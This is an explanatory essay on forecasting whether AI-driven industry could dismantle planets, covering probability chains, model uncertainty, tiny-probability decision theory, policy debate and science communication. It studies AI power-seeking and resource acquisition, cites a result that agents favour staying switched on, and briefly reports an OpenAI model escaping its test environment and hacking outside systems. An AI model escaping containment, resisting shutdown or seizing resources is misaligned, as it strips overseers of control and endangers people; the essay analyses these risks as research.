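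Both sets of numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey or a model. The two forecasters differ by at most a factor of ten at each step, but their totals differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The choice of a planet contributes most to the gap, and the arrival of AI contributes least. If the sceptic accepted the believer's figure for AI, the sceptic's total would rise only to 0.04%, but accepting the believer's figure for the choice would raise it to 0.15%. If the believer adopted the sceptic's figure for the choice, the believer's total would drop from 17% to 1.7%.

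Much of the public argument is about when AI will arrive, so it doesn't address most of this gap. Growth models help forecasters predict the pace of industry, and limits on waste heat help them predict its move into space. The choice of a planet depends on motives.

### Why anyone would want a planet's matter

Jessica Taylor argues in *On Eating the Sun* that more computers would help with almost any goal, and that the Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years that could be used to make them. She relies on a calculation by Seth Lloyd, who showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, most of which is in its mass. For one kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. She concludes that machines will probably convert at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and supporting equipment within 10,000 years.

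Taylor argues that if several groups compete, each has a strong reason to take the Sun's matter before its rivals do, because having more machines gives it an advantage. She expects a single system in charge, or several acting as one, to use the Sun too. It might be "somewhat 'environmentalist'" and avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, but it could later turn the machines into other machines.

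Taylor's 10,000-year timeline is less conservative than Taylor says because it requires so much energy. Lifting away half of the Sun's matter would take as much energy as the Sun emits in more than ten million years. Doing that in 10,000 years would require power averaging more than a thousand times the Sun's output. Fusion could supply it in principle, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 kilograms off the Sun. The timeline therefore depends on whether machines could build and cool reactors that produce that much power.

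The argument is also weaker for planets than for the Sun. The eight planets together have about 0.13% of the Sun's mass, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would value them mainly as a first step toward using the Sun. Taylor thinks the Earth's matter would probably be enough to build the computers that work out how to do that, but a smaller supply might also be enough.

### Why useful matter might stay where it is

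Even if more matter would help with nearly any goal, an AI might not take it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if an agent gains new options at no cost and keeps all its old ones, the best result it can expect cannot get worse. But taking Mercury apart would use time and machines, and it might provoke a response from rivals. The case for resource-seeking as a common aim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) depends on assuming that resources help with every possible goal, which involves "quite a bit of idealization".

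Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a thing can be useful to many agents without those agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that agents who do pursue power may stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Similarly, an AI might seek some metal from space without going so far as to dismantle Mercury.

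In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. For example, suppose switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on allows three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is better three times out of four. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

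Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the "off" outcome with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. The same mathematics now implies that most agents would go there. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. An AI could likewise arrange Mercury's atoms in countless ways, but it might consider nearly all of them equally useless.

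Thorstad also questions the idea that an AI would pursue a badly worded goal even if the results were terrible. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about an AI that controls mines and launchers, because a system can give good answers in conversation and still act badly. But it counts against the older idea that an AI would be unable to understand what people meant.

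Law and sentiment might also protect planets. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming celestial bodies, though it has no specific rule against dismantling one. Many people would object to losing a planet that humans have watched since prehistory, although probably fewer would object to losing Mercury than Mars. These protections work only if they restrain everyone who has the necessary machines. If ten independent groups each had a 5% chance of starting to dismantle a planet, and none could stop the others, the chance that at least one would start is about 40%.

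Some goals need little matter. An AI that wanted to prove a set of theorems or look after a city might never need more than the Earth could supply. A defender of Taylor's view could reply that such an AI might still want extra computers to check its work or guard against threats. But each addition would improve its chances of success less than the one before, and would still take resources and risk conflict.

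For a forecast to 2100, the best reason to assign a low probability to builders choosing a planet is that asteroids are easier to use. Industry that reached a millionth of Mercury's mass by then could have taken all its material from about 0.01% of the asteroid belt. Mercury's strong sunlight is a reason to start there anyway, so the probability shouldn't be close to zero, but 0.05 is easier to defend than 0.5 for a date this century. The asteroids' advantage would not last long if growth continued, because the builders would use up the belt after about 13 more doublings in mass.

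### How the time horizon changes the answer

Someone can think planetary disassembly is very unlikely by 2100 but likely within 10,000 years. Both judgments could be right if machines are able to take a planet apart and there is a fixed chance each century that someone will start.

| Chance per century | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
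| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The speed of growth hardly matters over such a long period. Even at the world economy's present growth rate, a million tonnes of machinery would grow to Mercury's mass in about 1,100 years. A forecaster can therefore drop the requirement for annual doubling, to which the sceptic gave one of the lowest probabilities. The sceptic might then give 0.8 to the arrival of AI, 0.5 to large-scale industry in space and 0.4 to the choice of a planet. Multiplied together, these would give 16%, about a thousand times the same person's figure for 2100.

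The table's assumption of a fixed chance per century may be wrong, though. A single government or AI system might establish a ban that lasts indefinitely. If there is a 60% chance of this happening early on, the probability that anyone ever dismantles a planet is at most 40%. Taylor is therefore also predicting that no such ban will last.

### How chains go wrong

A chain like this one can fall into Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, which makes the total too low. Joe Carlsmith, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%, notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a forecaster divides it into five equally likely steps. Each step should get about 87%. If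 the forecaster gives each step only 80% because that already sounds high, the total is 33% instead of 50%.

Ignoring correlation between the steps causes a larger error. If a forecaster thinks the sceptical and believing columns in the first table are equally likely to be right, the correct probability is 8.4%, the average of the two columns' totals. Averaging the two figures for each step and multiplying the averages gives 2.1%. This is too low because each successful step is evidence that the believing column is right, so the forecaster should raise the probabilities of the later steps.

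| Step | Simple average | Updated after the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robots can do nearly all human work by 2060 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Industry doubles every year or faster | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Industry moves off the Earth on a large scale | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Someone or something chooses a planet | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| All four | 2.1% | 8.4% |

By the last step, this forecaster should be about 99% sure that the believing column was right, and should use its figure of 0.5. People find it hard to imagine being that surprised and then estimate what they would think next. It helps to estimate the later steps as if writing in a year when the earlier ones have already happened.

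A chain, like a single story, covers only one route, so Carlsmith treats estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. In the planetary chain, if AI could do nearly all human work by 2040, industry could double every 18 months instead of every year and still finish the 38 doublings by 2097. A forecaster would have to add the probability of this slower route to the original total.

Listing the routes to an outcome can push its total probability too high, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Someone might think of ten independent ways a planet could break apart and give each a 2% chance because anything smaller feels dismissive. The total is then about 18%. If the right figure for each was 0.2%, the total should have been about 2%. Forecasters can catch some of these errors by also estimating the probability of the whole outcome directly and finding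 out why the two estimates differ.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that the argument is wrong, which forecasters often call model uncertainty. Let X be the outcome and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

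Suppose someone calculates a one-in-a-million chance that machines will dismantle a planet by 2100. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 5% chance of the outcome in that case, the total probability is about 0.05%, or 500 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculation would make almost no difference.

A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Experts make mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had ignored a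 reaction involving one form of lithium.

Long arguments offer more chances for error. Ord and colleagues examined an analysis of whether a particle collider in New York State could destroy the Earth. The analysis had about 30 steps and gave a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a flaw in the reasoning must be far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

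The correction affects low estimates much more than moderate ones. Suppose each total in the first table has a 5% chance of resting on a bad argument, in which case the right probability would be 2%. The sceptic's estimate then rises from 0.015% to about 0.11%, while the believer's falls only from 17% to 16%. The ratio between them falls from about 1,100 to 140. An estimate that planetary disassembly is almost certain would also need correcting, but downward.

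The 2% is the weak point because nobody has a good way to estimate what the probability would be if the argument failed. The same method could seem to justify worrying about anything. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that even dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some unknown way. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Planetary disassembly is different because people have described a mechanism for it.

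A forecast that something is unlikely is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments than on one precise argument. Someone might doubt that Mercury will be disassembled by 2100 because the planet would overheat, because asteroids are easier targets and because governments would object. If each argument had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. But a superintelligence might overcome several of these obstacles at once, so the failures are partly connected and the chance of all three failing is higher.

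### Small probabilities with enormous stakes

Someone making a decision also needs to know how much the outcome matters. The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has an expected loss of ten lives, the same as losing ten lives for certain.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) applies a related method to human extinction caused by AI. In its model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to build the AI if the risk could not be reduced to zero. The planner would accept some risk only if the benefit of extra wealth could grow without limit, because vast abundance might then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to lower the risk.

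Dismantling a planet is harder to value because people disagree about whether it would be good or bad. Someone who expects a Dyson swarm to support trillions of happy lives would see it as an enormous gain, while someone who expects it to block the Earth's sunlight would see it as the end of humanity. A forecaster should assign separate probabilities to the versions people would welcome and the versions they would fear.

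The stakes may also be so large that they dominate the expected value even when the probability is tiny. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to give the deal a positive expected value. Similarly, if someone claimed that taking planets apart could create 10³⁰ happy lives, the expected number of lives would exceed the number of people alive today even at a probability of one in a hundred quintillion.

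This result is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

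Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant implications. Reckless theories recommend giving up any certain good for a minuscule chance of something far better. Timid theories sometimes allow refusing an improvement, however large, because of a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Timidity has strange consequences, even though it may look like common sense. If total value has an upper limit, the importance of saving lives on Earth could depend on how many happy beings live in galaxies we can never reach.

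Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas object that the answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the sceptic's 0.015% chance of disassembly by 2100 would count. But if we split it evenly over the 75 years until then, each year's chance would be about 0.0002%, and we would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that discounts only the most extreme results, but they reject that too.

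In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025), Hiller and Hasan suggest another response. Refusing the mugger's offer might lead to equally unlikely rewards that are easy to overlook because nobody has mentioned them, and these can cancel out the reward he promises. This works well for claims with no evidence behind them, but less well when there is a reason to expect one result more than its opposite, as there may be for someone who builds self-copying mining machines. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) and argues that we can stop using formal decision theory when huge values lead to absurd advice.

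Most forecasts of planetary disassembly don't require settling this debate, because their probabilities are not small enough to raise it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same argument about AI disasters in general. Even the sceptic's 0.015% averages about two in a million per year, some 2,000 times the figure that Ord and colleagues cite for a large asteroid impact, and governments already spend money on studying asteroids. The debate matters more when someone relies on astronomical stakes to make up for a probability such as one in a trillion.

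### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, raise a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say that past cases are too different, and that there is no theory of technological progress and government comparable to the physics of asteroids.

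A forecaster's good track record is little reason to trust their small probabilities, because scores barely distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably detecting the difference would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

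They also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those proposing restrictions must justify their estimates. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to private forecasts of extinction or to public forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs.

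All of this applies even more strongly to planetary disassembly, which fewer people have studied. It is a good reason not to put a figure such as 17% into an official cost-benefit calculation. But doing nothing is one option among others, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* puts it, and a government that chooses it is also implicitly relying on a probability. If a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units, refusing it makes sense on expected value only if the chance of the loss is below 0.01%.

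A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the estimates are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is small, but thought they should also do some good if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people. That is a persuasive argument against banning AI research, but a much weaker one against paying a few engineers to study waste heat on Mercury.

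Another reader noted that the probability of a disaster depends on what people do about it. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, the risk of impact might be low only because everyone expected governments to deflect it. That would be no reason to cancel the attempt. A forecaster who assigns a 5% probability to the choice of a planet because a treaty seems likely should say so. Otherwise officials might use the 5% as a reason not to negotiate the treaty.

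### Which decisions would change

Most decisions people face now depend on the earlier steps of the chain. A government considering safety tests for AI or planning for mass unemployment has to act before anyone knows what will happen to Mercury.

| Decision | Step that matters most | Does the planetary outcome affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests for advanced AI | AI can do nearly all human work | Rarely, because the risks on Earth are already large |
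| Prepare for lost wages and rising energy demand | Industry doubles every year or faster | Hardly at all |
| Set rules for factories in orbit and on the Moon | Industry moves off the Earth | Somewhat |
| Negotiate a treaty on dismantling planets | Someone chooses a planet | Yes |

Suppose a testing programme would halve the risks from AI. Without it, there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units of value on Earth, so halving that risk is worth five units. Now add a 0.015% chance of losing 100,000 units in a harmful planetary transformation. Halving that risk is worth another 7.5 units, which brings the programme's total value to 12.5. If the programme costs two units, it is worthwhile even without counting the planetary risk. Counting that risk changes the decision only if the programme costs between 5 and 12.5 units.

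Larger stakes could justify a larger programme, even if they don't affect whether to have one. But a forecaster who wants to influence that decision will usually do better by improving the estimate of the risk on Earth, where there is more evidence and less disagreement about values.

A treaty on planets is the main exception, since it would matter only if the last step happened. It would take little effort to negotiate now, while nobody owns machines on Mercury and no company would lose money by agreeing. People could also wait, since the 28 doublings on Mercury would give them 28 years to object at one doubling a year, or 28 months at one a month. In either case, they could stop the work only if they still controlled the machines. If AI systems had taken control on Earth long before, the people who decided how to build and test those systems would in effect have decided what happened to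 Mercury.

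## How to describe these outcomes to a general audience

A treaty on dismantling planets would need support from voters and officials who may never have heard of the idea. Anyone explaining the idea must decide which numbers to give, how much of the scenario to describe and whether to mention planets. Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about AI risk, but apparently none about planets.

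### Distant risks and present harms

People often object that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

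Participants then rated what AI can cause, how likely this is within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | First result | Repeat with 4,800 people | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 | Yes, both times |
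| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 | Only the first time |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 | No, but the first narrowly missed |

Only the −0.42 result supports the objection, and it disappeared in the larger study. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

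These results show that a person can worry about both. A parliament or a newspaper may not be able to, because its time or space is limited, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how institutions divide their attention. They also compared catastrophe with other subjects, not one kind of catastrophe with another.

Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. They later split the question because the answers might mix likelihood with impact. The wording also mixes what AI could do with what it will do, and readers could easily confuse the two in a sentence about dismantling planets to build a Dyson swarm.

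### Which messages persuade people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

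This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. With three messages per theme, one bad message can lower the theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality scored so poorly that removing it raises the theme's average to zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Someone explaining a forecast wants readers to come away with accurate beliefs. A message can be good at one and bad at the other, so the most accurate sentence about Mercury might not persuade anyone to sign a petition.

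Surveys also suggest that people who reject messages about extinction often care more about other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up on a poll in which 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more, though they may still think the risk is real.

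The most recent test is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to rate each line as they hear it. In July, conservative and liberal focus groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, a new script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no sample size or figures. It had also changed other parts of the script.

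The data-centre satellites planned by Google and SpaceX are very weak evidence about a Dyson swarm, but readers may find them convincing if a writer uses them as a real-world example for planetary scenarios. The Hugging Face attack is real evidence that AI agents can escape control, but not that they could run a mine on another planet.

Newcomers seem especially easy to sway. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions for about 50. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

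| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. All of the change among the experts came from two people. Still, those who knew least changed their estimates the most, and their confidence also rose the most. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes a hard question feel settled, which would be a bad result for a subject as uncertain as planetary disassembly.

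No published experiment seems to have compared a message about dismantled planets with one that describes the same risk in terms of hacking, viruses or robots. Trippenbach and colleagues mention nanomachines and "incomprehensible megaprojects" as dangers that nobody has a reference point for, but neither was among their six themes. All advice on this point, including the advice below, is therefore conjecture.

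Researchers could easily test this by giving readers one of two versions of an article and asking them a day later what the forecast was, what it assumed and whether they trusted the writer. If about half of readers normally remember the assumption, researchers would need about 1,600 readers per version to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is about 3,200 readers in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

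### Words, ranges and fear

Research on climate reports can help forecasters choose between words and numbers when describing probabilities. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%, but readers took both phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%. Their interpretations came closer to the panel's definitions when the sentences also included the numbers.

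This probably applies to AI, because both subjects involve expert forecasts that most readers can't check. The error could be larger, though. Metaculus's figure for a swarm is 0.3%, so a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% would overestimate it by a factor of nearly 70. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it wouldn't distinguish 0.3% from a probability 20 times smaller.

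Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce readers' trust less than some writers fear. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They told people how uncertain facts were about subjects such as migration and unemployment. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when they described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range.

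The experiments support giving a range, but they were about present-day facts that someone had measured. A reader who sees a range from 0.05% to 20% may correctly conclude that nobody really knows. Saying who holds each end of the range also helps, because readers may otherwise assume that the truth lies in the middle.

A probability should also be given with the event and date it refers to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists "p(doom)" figures of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Musk and between 10% and 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Such lists rarely make clear whether the estimates refer to the same disaster or the same century. To its credit, Axios also quotes Hinton's remark that anyone giving such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

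Frightening people can change their attitudes. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed studies of messages that appeal to fear, combining 248 samples with about 27,000 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person above about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no conditions under which the messages backfired.

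This fits poorly with one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations for their results, that reminders of death make people defensive. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. But many of the messages in the fear review were about health, and they worked better when they included something people could do, such as getting vaccinated. Most readers can do nothing about Mercury, so fear is unlikely to help them, and it would not make their estimates more accurate.

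Trippenbach and colleagues make the more useful point that people consistently underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, so a forecast that depends on it feels unrealistic. It is clearer to give readers the total number of robots after ten and twenty years than to say that the number doubles every year and leave them to do the arithmetic. It also helps to explain afterward why the doubling might stop.

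### How a most likely year became a deadline

In January 2026, newspapers around the world covered Daniel Kokotajlo's revised forecast as though he had postponed the end of humanity itself. The Irish Examiner ran *The Guardian*'s story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* referred to a "doom timeline". TechCentral.ie went furthest with *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), since a deadline is a date by which something has to happen.

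*AI 2027* explains in a November 2025 note that 2027 was only the most likely single year for AGI, not a firm date. This is a much weaker claim than it sounds. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but they would still see an 80% chance that AGI comes in another year or never. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

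At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted on 27 January, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead explained what reporters had got wrong. Several had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. Reporters had also presented that date as Kokotajlo's view, though it came from Lifland's inputs, which the website showed by default.

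| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Dates in the newspapers | 2027, for AI that codes by itself | 2034, for superintelligence | 7 years, between different milestones |

The headlines then presented these as dates for the end of humanity, although the new model covers only when AI reaches certain abilities and how fast it improves. The newspapers noted that the update gave no date for humanity's destruction, which makes it sound as if the team had withdrawn one. In one of the scenario's two endings, people die in mid-2030. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a story in the magazine Inc, puts this three years earlier, claiming at the start that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in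 April 2027".

The articles were often more careful than their headlines, but anyone who read only the headlines would have missed the details. The Irish Examiner's sixth paragraph explains that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected AGI later. The Independent put the delay at about three years, which is close to the real change.

Kokotajlo's team made the mistake easier to make. It put a year in the title, and it admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely dates very prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. In April the AI Futures Project introduced another update with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and by August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. The reasoning behind January's newspaper coverage would imply that the end of humanity had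 then moved closer.

News coverage largely left out the planetary part of the story. The Irish Examiner reports that the AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, and The Independent mentions infrastructure. Both report the extinction, but neither mentions the much larger physical change that follows it, when planetary material is made into satellites in 2035.

### Whether to mention planets at all

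Jessica Taylor has defended writing about AI taking apart the Sun on the grounds that people otherwise think of intelligence as a line going up on a graph. They can agree that AI will become superintelligent while picturing nothing more than higher scores on mathematics tests. Describing a physical milestone like this rules out that interpretation.

Others think leaving out the strangest part would be dishonest. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that audiences notice when someone is trying to manage them, and that it is better to be blunt. Lifland gives a related reason in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying the team wrote AI 2027 because it knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

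Critics reply that such images make the whole subject look silly. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that debate about AI can get confused with films about killer robots. Someone new to the subject may see a title about eating the Sun and wonder why they should care. But the dial tests suggest that a message can resemble science fiction and still be persuasive. People in the August groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and the script itself mentioned the likeness, yet Engagious found it more persuasive than the first script. However, that script centered on something that had already happened.

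The critics' best academic source is *AI going rogue?*, in which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They argue that this speculation gets in the way of regulating the harm AI does now. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a writer begins with "if this happens" and ends up treating it as fact.

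The warning fits the press coverage of *AI 2027* very well. But the review covers only papers listed in two academic databases by September 2024, and much of the argument about planets appears in books, blogs and forums. The review's criticism of the papers may be right and still not apply to the engineering calculations for Mercury, whose assumptions are explicit.

In a 2023 editorial that *Big Bang, Low Bar* disputes, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the editors' worry that doomsday talk distracts individual readers, but they don't address the expert's concern that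 writers choose subjects for the wrong reason.

Some critics believe these stories benefit AI companies. An essay in Undark argues that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI developers much less than dealing with immediate harm. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that institutes close to the industry spread such speculation and that eager media coverage makes it more sensational. A company's motive is a reason to check its claim against other sources, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, SpaceX described its satellites as a first step towards using all of the Sun's power, which makes an ordinary licence application sound like the start of a Dyson swarm.

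Whether honesty requires a writer to mention planetary disassembly depends on how likely the writer thinks it is. Someone who gives it a 20% chance this century and describes only job losses is hiding an important part of their view. Someone who gives it 0.05% can leave it out of an article about jobs without misleading anyone, but should mention it in an article about how far superintelligence might go. If the image of a dismantled planet would put readers off, a writer can use a nearer milestone that is just as physical, such as mines, factories and power stations that keep running and expanding with no people. This example also shows that superintelligence would mean more than higher test scores, and there is far more evidence about it than about planetary disassembly.

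### Two sentences rewritten

Here is an overstated sentence of a familiar kind: "Within years of overtaking us, AI will take the planets apart." A better version is longer:

If AI and robots can do nearly all human work by 2060, a sceptic might put the chance that machines will have removed a millionth of any planet's mass by 2100 at 5 in 10,000. A believer might put it at about 2,000 in 10,000. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how fast industry can grow, whether it will move into space, and why anyone would choose a planet over asteroids.

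The sentence assumes one step of the four-step chain, so the numbers come from multiplying the probabilities of the other three. This gives 0.05% for the illustrative sceptic and 21% for the illustrative believer. No survey has covered this question, so a journalist should replace both figures with estimates from named people where possible.

| Part | Overstated version | Rewritten version | Reason for the change |
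|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "Take the planets apart" | A millionth of one planet's mass | Astronomers could check it |
| Condition | "Overtaking us" | AI and robots do nearly all human work by 2060 | AI could overtake us at thinking without running a mine |
| Horizon | "Within years" | By 2100 | Forty years allows for the necessary doublings |
| Probability | "Will" | 5 to about 2,000 in 10,000 | "Will" claims certainty, and the shared denominator makes the gap easy to see |
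| Disagreement | None | Growth, the move into space and the choice of a planet | Readers can see what evidence would change the estimate |

The opposite error is just as easy to make: "Superintelligence may get better test scores, but industry beyond the Earth is science fiction." The same two forecasters would support this instead:

> If AI and robots can do nearly all human work by 2060, a sceptic might see a 1 in 100 chance that industry beyond the Earth will use more energy in 2100 than people use today. A believer might put the chance at about 40 in 100. They disagree about how quickly machines can build more machines and whether waste heat will push industry off the planet.

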